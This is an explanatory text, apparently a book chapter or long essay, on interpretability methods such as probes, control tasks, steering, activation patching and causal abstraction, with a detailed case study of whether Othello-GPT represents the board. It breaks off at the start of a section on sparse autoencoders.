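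Other researchers also recommend starting with behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists looking for a mechanism usually start by describing what it is supposed to explain. They then use patterns of breakdown and odd results in edge cases to narrow down the candidates. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends first specifying the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success, then choosing baselines for comparison, such as random directions in activation space.

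### Training a probe

To train a probe, the researcher collects sentences and labels each one according to whether its subject is plural. She runs the model on every sentence and records the activations at one layer, just before the verb. The probe takes these activations as input and predicts the label, at first randomly. A training procedure compares each prediction with the label and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the error, while the language model's weights stay fixed. She then tests the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about whether the subject is plural.

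A probe's score needs a baseline for comparison, a point Belinkov (2021) makes in *Probing Classifiers* with the example of a probe that scores 87.8. If 85% of the test sentences had singular subjects, a probe that always answered "singular" would be right 85% of the time. Some researchers also train the same probe on a randomised version of the network. A probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features, so only the improvement over that baseline reflects what the model has learned.

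Another problem is that a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. If a layer preserves the words of the sentence, a large enough probe could learn to find the subject among them even if the language model never does. Researchers therefore usually keep probes small, and many use *linear* probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a clever friend's success doesn't show that you could follow the clues, but a child's success does.

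*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe could have achieved by memorising. Suppose the real task is to read off each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "cabinet" might always be a 7 and "table" always a 2. The labels follow no pattern, and the probe can learn them only one word at a time. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With some invented figures:

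| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small probe | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Large probe | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is poor evidence about the model. Belinkov reports Hewitt and Liang's finding that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity. It is less clear how to design a control task for a property of a whole sentence.

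In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers who want the best estimate of how much information the activations carry should use the most complex probe they can. This is right for the information condition, which requires only that the activations carry the information. A small probe gives better evidence about exploitability, because its success shows that the information is available without much further computation. Harding proposes that researchers look for the simplest probe at each level of accuracy and use several of these probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read the activations.

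### Information that the model does not use

Yetman concludes that if a carefully chosen probe succeeds, the network can exploit the information. This goes a little too far. A deep network could *learn* anything that a small linear probe can learn, so the probe's success shows that such a network could come to use the information. But the later layers of a trained model have fixed weights, and may not use it at all.

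Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed in 2021 that this can happen. As Belinkov explains, they altered a model's training data so that a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made the property useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. The remedy is to intervene, as Yetman's method already does.

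### Steering

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a layer computes only two numbers, and that for "The keys to the cabinet" they are (2, 1). A linear probe for the subject's number has the weights (0.6, 0.8). We can picture these weights as a direction, an arrow of length 1. The probe's score is

$$(2 \times 0.6) + (1 \times 0.8) = 2$$

and a positive score means "plural". To make the state read as singular, the researcher subtracts four times the direction:

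$$(2, 1) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.4, -2.2)$$

The new score is (−0.4 × 0.6) + (−2.2 × 0.8) = −2. She then runs the later layers on the altered numbers. Researchers call this *steering*. If the model's choice of verb depends on this state, "is" should now be the more probable verb.

She could also subtract only twice the direction, which gives (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0. This *ablates* the information the probe detected, removing it without replacing it. The model should then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities, unless it can get the subject's number from somewhere else.

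Ablating one direction may not remove a property from the model's activations, because the same information can lie along several directions. With *iterative null space projection*, researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. If the later layers can also use it non-linearly, the model has not lost the information.

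### Harding's control condition

The same two numbers may also carry information about other things. Suppose a second probe, with the weights (0.8, −0.6), measures whether the text is formal. Its score before the steering was (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.6) = 1. Its score afterwards was (−0.4 × 0.8) + (2.2 × 0.6), which is also 1. The two probes' directions are at right angles, so moving along one does not change the score along the other.

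A third probe, with weights (1, 0), might detect whether the subject is a physical object. The steering also lowers this probe's score from 2 to −0.4, so the probe now classifies the keys as abstract. If the model's output then changed, we could not tell whether the change in number or the change in physicality caused it.

Harding designed her *control condition* to deal with this problem. An intervention on one property meets the condition for a second property if it leaves the predictions of successful probes for the second property approximately unchanged. She measures the change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If we convert scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the formality probe gives 73% before and after the intervention, so the divergence is zero. The physical-object probe goes from 88% to 40%, a divergence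 of about 0.72 bits, so the intervention fails the condition for that property.

Harding gives an example in which BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, expecting BERT to assign "wave" and "waves" about equal probabilities, and it does. But she doesn't know that the intervention has also scrambled the information about the sentence's grammatical structure. The probabilities may be about equal because BERT can no longer identify which noun is the subject.

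Nobody can check every property. Once there are more properties than activations in a layer, the properties' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. Harding recommends controlling for as many properties as possible, since extra probes take little compute to train. She also recommends making the smallest change that has the intended effect, which gives some protection against side effects on properties nobody thought of. Researchers can also compare the side effects with those of a random change of the same size. If two properties still can't be separated, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Yetman adopts the control condition and adds that a failure to separate two contents is informative about how the network works.

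Barez and colleagues check side effects in the model's behaviour instead of in its activations. Their *specificity* score is an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If ablating the state lowers the model's performance by 44 percentage points on verbs, 4 on tense and 2 on naming capital cities, the ablation's specificity is 44/50, or 0.88.

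When the hypothesis is about a representation, the researcher should calculate this score using control behaviours to which the proposed content is irrelevant. Yetman would expect a state that represents the subject as plural to affect pronouns as well as verbs, so counting pronouns among the controls would lower the score for an effect that the hypothesis predicts.

### Activation patching

In steering, the researcher chooses a direction and how far to push the activations along it. In *activation patching*, she copies activations from another run of the same model. She might run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and then on "The keys to the cabinet", and copy some activations from the second run into the first.

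This pair of phrases is useful because the nearest noun is "cabinet" in both. A state that only tracked the nearest noun would have nearly the same value in both runs, so copying it from one to the other should make no difference. Copying a state that tracked the subject should make the model predict "are".

Barez and colleagues describe a common way of measuring the result. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 in the first run and 0.90 in the second, and patching raises the first figure to 0.73. The patch has recovered

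$$\frac{0.73 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.8$$

or 80% of the difference. They warn that the measure can go above 1 or below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ to begin with.

The result also depends on how many activations a researcher copies. If she replaced every activation at a layer, the rest of the calculation would repeat the second run, so she would recover 100% of the difference without learning which activations carry the subject's number.

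Harding raises two further problems with patching. It works best with pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, and these are hard to find outside simple cases. It also relies on the model having represented the second input correctly. Copying a state from the run on the second input shows what would happen if the model had been in that state. If the model misrepresented that input as well, the result does not show what happens when it gets the property right.

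### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test a whole algorithm in a similar way, using *causal abstraction*. They write down a simple algorithm with named variables and look for parts of the network that correspond to each variable. They then change a variable and the matching part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 7. Under this hypothesis, the stored result should be 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. If we copy the state that supposedly holds it from the second run into the first, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the state actually holds the sum of the last two numbers, the network should answer 1 + 12 = 13. The original sums are 6 and 16, so the network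 can't produce either predicted answer just by repeating one of its earlier runs.

The matching state may not be a single activation or a neat group of them. A method called *distributed alignment search* looks for it by re-describing the activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the formula for one swap:

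$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $W$ converts activations into a new set of readings, $D$ picks out the readings that supposedly encode the variable, and $I - D$ picks out the rest. The formula takes the chosen readings from the source run and the rest from the target run, then converts the result back into activations.

In the two-number example, $W$ could consist of the probes for number and formality. The activation (2, 1) then has the readings 2 and 1. Suppose a sentence with a singular subject has the activation (1.2, −3.4), whose readings are −2 and 3. If we replace the first reading of the original activation with −2 and keep its second, we get −2 and 1, which convert back to the activation (−0.4, −2.2). Steering produced the same activation, but here a real sentence determined how far to move.

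Distributed alignment search optimises $W$ until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then test $W$ on new pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted output, which is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

### A correlate instead of the feature

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed how a probe can detect something other than what the researcher was looking for. As Yetman recounts, they trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 30 billion weights, using six datasets of true and false statements. The probes distinguished the true statements from the false ones with accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance.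 Training the probes on all the original statements together with other negated examples did not help enough. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

Below-chance accuracy can help show what a probe detects. Suppose a probe detects only whether the names in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in "Paris is the capital of France". It will wrongly classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and "Rome is not the capital of France" as false. A probe that had simply stopped working would be right about half the time.

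Yetman replies that this is the same problem as BERT's reliance on overlapping words, except that here the probe relies on the correlate. On this view, probes are still useful because a successful one shows that the activations carry information about the feature, even if only through a correlate. Yetman argues that not every correlation is spurious. Cells in the primary visual cortex, for example, respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

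This supports the claim that the activations carry information, but it doesn't establish what they represent. Cells in the visual cortex represent objects because later stages of the visual system use their signals to recognise and reach for those objects. To make a similar claim about LLaMA, we would need to know how its later layers use the state that the probes found.

The remedy is to test cases that separate the feature from its likely correlates, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with negation. For the model that chooses verbs, the researcher should train the probe on simple sentences and then try it on "The key to the cabinets". The state probably tracks the subject if the probe outputs "singular" and the model writes "is", and the nearest noun if the probe outputs "plural" and the model writes "are". She also needs the intervention to show that the state affects the verb, but it can't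 replace this test, because pushing the state towards "plural" would produce "are" whichever noun it tracks.

### Back-up causes

An intervention can also leave the output unchanged even though the state helped cause it. Yetman imagines a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either would have been enough, so the house's destruction is *overdetermined*, and preventing only one of them would not have saved it. Networks often contain similar redundancy. One common training technique encourages it by switching off random parts of the network, so that the network learns not to depend on any single part.

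If we had a time machine, Yetman says, we could go back and prevent the grease fire, then go back again and prevent the lightning. With a language model we effectively have one, because we can run it on the same input as often as we like and remove something different each time. Suppose the model has two copies of the subject's number and chooses the right verb in 96% of sentences:

| Intervention | Right verb |
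|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Remove copy A | 96% |
| Remove copy B | 95% |
| Remove both | 52% |
| Keep copy A but replace the other relevant states | 94% |

Barez and colleagues define *necessity* as the share of performance lost when one removes a component, and *sufficiency* as the share kept when one replaces everything else. Copy A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 94/96, or 0.98, which together suggest that there is a back-up. However, the scores depend on the scale used to measure performance. Removing both copies leaves the model almost guessing, but their combined necessity is only 1 − 52/96 = 0.46. A measure that is zero at chance would describe the loss better.

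Running the model again is easy, but knowing what to remove is harder. Twenty candidate states form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Grant and colleagues cite several studies in which redundant or interacting parts of a network were hard to enumerate with current methods.

A back-up may also start working only when the main cause fails, like a spare generator. Unlike in Yetman's burning house, the back-up then did not help to produce the original output, but removing the main state will again seem to have no effect. Harding suggests looking at the layers between the intervention and the output. Researchers can convert each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, as though the model had stopped there. If "are" becomes less likely straight after the intervention and recovers some layers later, a back-up has probably taken over.

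Yetman adds that finding a back-up does not make a representational explanation worse. A beaver may build a dam both because it hears running water and because it copies other beavers, and learning this is part of explaining why it builds. Researchers who stimulate the human brain with magnetic pulses also have to deal with overlapping and redundant causes, and nobody thinks this rules out causal explanation in neuroscience. This is a good reply to the worries about back-ups and about several contents sharing a vehicle. Yetman goes further and concludes that these methods are "safe from in-principle difficulties", but does not discuss the next three problems.

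### Activations that the model never produces

Harding mentioned in 2023 that an intervention might move activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely. Grant and colleagues studied the problem systematically in 2025 and showed that it can arise even when every number comes from a real run. Suppose a layer's activations always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0), so the model never produces it. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, and all three pushed activations away from their natural distribution.

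Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how this can mislead. It answers "A" if any of three units is active. They took the average difference between the activations for A inputs and those for B inputs, and added it to the B inputs, expecting the answer to become "A". It did, but not always for the right reason:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
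| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Natural inputs never activate the third unit. For the first kind of B input, the intervention changed the answer by activating a pathway that the network does not otherwise use. A researcher who saw only the answers would think she had found how the network recognises A.

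An intervention can also have effects that show up only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues gave a version of the network a third possible answer, "C", which depends partly on a signal from the context. This signal normally had to reach 1 to produce "C", but after the intervention anything above 0.75 was enough. Someone who tested the network only with signals of 0.75 or below would not have noticed the change.

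This weakens Yetman's inference that if steering a state changes the relevant behaviour, we can feel confident that the state meets the behaviour and role conditions. In Grant and colleagues' network, the behaviour can change exactly as predicted through a route that plays no part in the network's ordinary operation. The problem would remain even if brain stimulation can also produce unnatural activity; neuroscientists would then have it too.

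Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the later layers read only the direction (0.6, 0.8), a change along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) does not affect them, however unusual the resulting activation. Whether an unnatural activation matters can also depend on what the researcher is claiming. A disturbance inside a block of layers may undermine a claim about one of those layers but not a claim about what the whole block computes.

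To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for an alignment. It pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations was 0.032 after training on the outputs alone and 0.007 after training on a version of the penalty alone. Training on the penalty also made the alignments work better on classes of input left out of training.

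They acknowledge that an intervention that stays closer to natural activations may still open a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions stray from natural activations and repeat them in varied contexts.

### Two explanations that both fit

Even perfect results can fit more than one explanation, a problem known as *non-identifiability*. For example, a tiny network might detect whether exactly one of two lamps is on. Its middle layer computes two numbers. The first is 1 if at least one lamp is on, and the second is 1 if both are. The network outputs "yes" if the first number minus the second is greater than 0.5.

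Alice says that the layer represents "at least one" and "both", and the next layer combines them. Bob says that the layer already represents "exactly one", in the difference between the two numbers, and the next layer just reads it off. Each can test their claim by swapping the proposed state between inputs.

To test Alice's account, we take the first number from a run with both lamps off, (0, 0), and put it into a run with both on, (1, 1). This gives (0, 1), and the difference of −1 produces "no", as she predicts. To test Bob's, we take the difference from a run with one lamp on, (1, 0), and put it into the run with both on, keeping the second number. This gives (2, 1), and the network outputs "yes", as he predicts. Both accounts pass every swap of this kind. We can't choose between them by rejecting unnatural activations either, because the network never produces (0, 1) or (2, 1) by itself.

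Williams and colleagues argue against the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and the best description depends on what they want to explain or control. Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into a list of simpler features. Depending on the researcher's settings, the same model yields a shorter list of broad features or a longer list of narrow ones, which would be a failure only if there were one correct list to find.

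Their view works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, which can all be true together, but less well when two accounts disagree about content. A model that tracks the subject and a model that tracks the nearest noun will treat "The key to the cabinets" differently, whatever the researcher is interested in.

Researchers can try to decide between the explanations by looking for further behaviour on which they disagree. Suppose the lamp network also had to answer whether any lamp was on, and used the same first number to do so. Alice's account would then explain both answers, while Bob would have to add something to his. If the network has no other behaviour, there may be nothing more to find out, and a cautious researcher would report both accounts. She should also rerun her method with different random starting points, as Barez and colleagues recommend, to see whether it still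 produces the same explanation.

### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search usually restricts $W$ to a linear map, and a more flexible map can make the test worthless. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map can align any algorithm with a neural network.

For example, suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers by look-up. It has a different activation for each set of three numbers and a stored answer for each activation, and it never computes a partial sum. A sufficiently flexible map could still convert the activation for 1, 2 and 3 into a description that includes "the first number is 1", "the first two add up to 3" and "the third number is 3". If we change the sum of the first two to 9, the map can convert the new description back into the activation for 1, 8 and 3, and the network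 will retrieve the stored answer, 12. An algorithm that computes the partial sum would give the same answer, so the network passes a test designed to detect the partial sum, even though only the map computed it.

This difficulty resembles the one with large probes, but here it affects an intervention, which was supposed to show what the network itself does. It is a particular problem for Yetman, who wants to rule out the look-up table as an explanation.

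Researchers can take similar precautions by keeping the map simple, testing it on inputs that were not used to find it, and trying to align the same algorithm with a randomised copy of the network. If the algorithm also aligns with the randomised copy, the result is not evidence about what the trained network learned. A linear map is much less likely to produce a spurious match, but it will miss any state that the network encodes non-linearly, as a linear probe would.

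## Does a model trained on Othello moves represent the board?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3, D3" is enough to record a game, but it doesn't include colours or captures. The disc on D3 may change colour several times without D3 ever appearing in the list again. To work out whose disc it is, a reader has to know the rules and reconstruct the board. This makes Othello a convenient test case. Researchers can train a network only on lists of moves, and because they can calculate the correct board after every move, they know what to look for inside the network.

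In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello. It has the same type of architecture as a language model, but only about 25 million weights and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They gave it neither the rules nor the information that the squares form a grid.

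### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the most probable move was legal 99.99% of the time for the random-game version, 94.83% for the championship version and 6.71% for an untrained network.

To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another version on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but 99.98% of the network's moves were still legal. Even if a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the errors were in those games, 99.92% of its moves in them would still have been legal.

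Yetman uses this result to argue against the look-up table explanation, and it does rule out a table of whole move sequences. It doesn't show what the network does instead. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training. A set of short rules, each covering a small part of the board, could also work just as well after a new opening.

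### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The lowest error rates they found in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

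Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a probe might recover the list of moves and work out the board by itself. The untrained network helps address this worry. It also preserves some information about the moves, but the non-linear probe could do little with it, so most of the probe's success with the random-game network depends on something that network learned. The random-game network might still have learned only to store the moves in a more convenient form, and Li and colleagues had to intervene on it to rule that out.

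### Changing one square

If three squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and nothing, Black can legally play on the empty square, because a disc there would trap the white one. If the middle disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another line. A network that uses a representation of the board should therefore stop predicting this move when an experimenter changes its representation of the middle disc from white to black.

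Li and colleagues made 1,000 such changes, each to one square of a board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this in each layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the network's predictions without the intervention were checked against the same edited boards.

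In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could not arise in any legal game. The network averaged 0.06 errors per case, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to these boards, so the network cannot have retrieved its answers from memorized sequences.

The interventions might have worked through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in Grant and colleagues' small network. But that intervention only had to change a single answer, while the Othello interventions had to produce the right set of moves for a thousand different boards. An accidental pathway would have to mimic the rules of Othello to do that, so this explanation is unlikely.

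Li and colleagues also changed the squares one by one to see which affected a particular prediction. In the random-game network, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict strong moves and not just legal ones.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong feature. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best results for the random-game network were:

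| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. If a network stores $m$ and $t$, a linear probe can only compute a sum of the form $am + bt + c$. To give both kinds of black disc a positive score, it needs

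$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0$$

which together imply that $c$ is positive. To give both kinds of white disc a negative score, it needs

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0$$

which imply that $c$ is negative. So no linear probe can do it. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 76.5%, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

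The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. The labels are the researchers' shorthand and do not imply that the network thinks of itself as a player.

Flipping a square also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and likewise reported near-perfect control over the predicted moves.

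Once we know whose turn it is, "black" and "mine" carry the same information, so we can't use Yetman's information condition to decide which of them the network represents. How the network uses the state is a better guide. The same direction has the same effect on both players' turns, whereas a direction for "black" would have to be reversed after every move. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that use only the mover's previous moves, and others that use only the opponent's. The state is therefore better described as representing whose disc it is than what colour it is. When a disc isn't flipped, its value in the state still changes from one turn to the next.

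The episode also shows that negative probing results can mislead. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compare this to finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravitation uses that quantity, even though it looks like an awkward way to represent distance.

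### Many local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board. Another team tried to reverse-engineer the process in 2024. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) summarises what they found as "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game.

One rule concerned four neighbouring squares in a line, A4 to D4. If someone had just played A4, and B4 and C4 were occupied, the early layers pushed the states for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the player who just moved is now the opponent and may have captured the discs in between. But the rule also applied when one of the discs was "mine", and later layers then corrected the mistake.

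The team found similar rules for predicting the next move from the board. Individual neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers typically made the corresponding move slightly less probable and barely affected the others. Some other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. The move count is useful because, for example, nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

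The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many independent rules of this kind, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned one compact procedure. The network's limited depth is a reason to expect local rules. A person would update the board after each move and work out the next update from the result. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need one layer per move. It has eight layers, and a full game has 60 moves.

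### Moves before the board

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network does not always use the complete board to choose its moves. If it did, their probes should be able to read all 64 squares correctly at an earlier layer than the first one that gives the right set of legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

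The trend remained when only 90% of the squares had to be correct, and when only the squares that made the moves legal were counted, so it probably doesn't arise just because the network can do without some squares. A more likely explanation is that the network has a shortcut for the later stages. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so it might do well by checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it.

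The network's representation of the board still affects its predictions at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues changed squares in that representation after move 30, the predictions contained 0.11 errors on average, against 1.99 without the change. They suggest that the network may have several ways of finding legal moves, or that it may start with a simple method and use the board to refine the result in later layers. Either way, the represented board is one cause of the late moves, but probably not the only one.

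### Is the board coherent, and does it carry over?

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a board representation than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

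Researchers proposed two stricter tests. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and different continuations after two that lead to different boards. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, and the version trained on championship games did poorly. When the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal moves, the random-game version still produced almost perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. Part of this difference may reflect the training task, since experts rarely make the sort of moves that the researchers substituted.

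The 2025 study asked whether a network trained on Othello would use the board to learn something new. Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few sequences of moves with the labels of the resulting boards. They did this with many different sets of labels. A network that relied on the board should tend to give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and different answers for two that don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network with the same type of architecture as Othello-GPT scored:

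| | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict Othello moves gave the network no advantage in this task, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. In a related test, they trained a network with another architecture to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but its errors left the set of legal moves unchanged. They concluded that such networks often recover only enough of the board to find the next move.

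This contradicts the probing results less than it seems to. A probe that reads each square with 99.6% accuracy, and whose errors are independent, will get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time ($0.996^{64}$). The two kinds of test also measure different things. Interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its states for the squares when it predicts a move, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether further training would make a network put such states to a new use. A network could easily use the states to predict moves without learning to put them to that new use.

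### Checking the four conditions

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a state for each square that meets Yetman's information condition, since a linear probe can read off whether the square is empty or holds the mover's or the opponent's disc. Because the probe is so simple, the later layers could plausibly exploit this information, and the interventions show that they do.

The behaviour condition is harder to judge because it depends on which behaviour we want to explain. The network is robust at choosing legal moves, and still succeeds with new games, an opening missing from training, and replaced moves. But Yetman requires a representation to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. The tests from 2025 give no sign that a network trained on Othello can readily use its internal board for other tasks, so the evidence supports Harding's narrower kind of claim, about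 this one task.

The states meet the role condition, because changing the state for a square changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. Other causes probably also contribute to the predictions in the second half of the game. The states also meet Harding's condition that a representation could be wrong. When an experimenter flips the state for a square, the network predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board but are illegal on the real one, as we would expect if it misrepresented that square.

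The local rules are compatible with this representation, because they describe how the network works out the states of the squares and how it gets from those states to a move. The rule about A4 changes the states for B4, C4 and D4, so a description of what it does already refers to the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for more neurons that follow rules, still describes a two-step process in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

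The rules do conflict with the stronger claim that the network has learned Othello as a person might, with one general rule for captures that applies anywhere on the board. A rule that went straight from the list of moves to a prediction would also compete with the board representation as an explanation. The late-game shortcuts and the neurons that respond to the number of moves may be part of such a rule. They can't be the whole explanation, because then editing the network's representation of a square wouldn't change its predictions so accurately.

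The best-supported conclusion is therefore that Othello-GPT represents who owns each square and uses this information to predict legal moves. The evidence does not show that it has a unified model of the board that it could use for any purpose.

### From Othello to language

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict the next token can give a network representations of things that are never mentioned in its input. This refutes the argument that such training can only produce a store of word sequences. It also shows that researchers can use probes to find a representation and interventions to test whether it affects the network's output, at least when they know what to look for.

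The Othello result can't show that any particular language model has representations. GPT-3 has 7,000 times as many weights as Othello-GPT, and its training text contains jokes, mistakes and lies, whereas every game in Othello-GPT's training data followed the same few rules. Those rules also determine the correct board exactly, yet the first researchers still chose the wrong labels for their probes. Knowing what a probe should look for is much harder with ordinary text, because a passage usually has no comparable correct answer.

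The model trained on championship games may be a better guide to language models, because people produced its training data for their own purposes and the data covers only a small part of the possible games. Its board was harder to read, and it performed badly on unusual moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where those trained on random routes recovered more of the street map than those trained on the shortest routes. So the clearest evidence that a model represents the board comes from training on random games, which are unlike the text used to train language models.

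*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the Othello task with several larger language models, some of which had already been trained on ordinary text. It argues that these models also learn the layout of the board. This suggests that the result does not depend on one small network, but the models were still learning from lists of Othello moves. Researchers have to test a language model on sentences to find out what it represents when it processes them.

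## What representations have been found in large language models?

Nobody can say in advance which internal states a language model should pass through when it completes a sentence about Dallas. Researchers who work with ordinary text, unlike those who studied Othello-GPT, must therefore find candidate representations before they can test any. Most of the recent evidence from full-size models comes from studies that search for candidates and then test them by intervening on the model.

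### Sparse autoencoders

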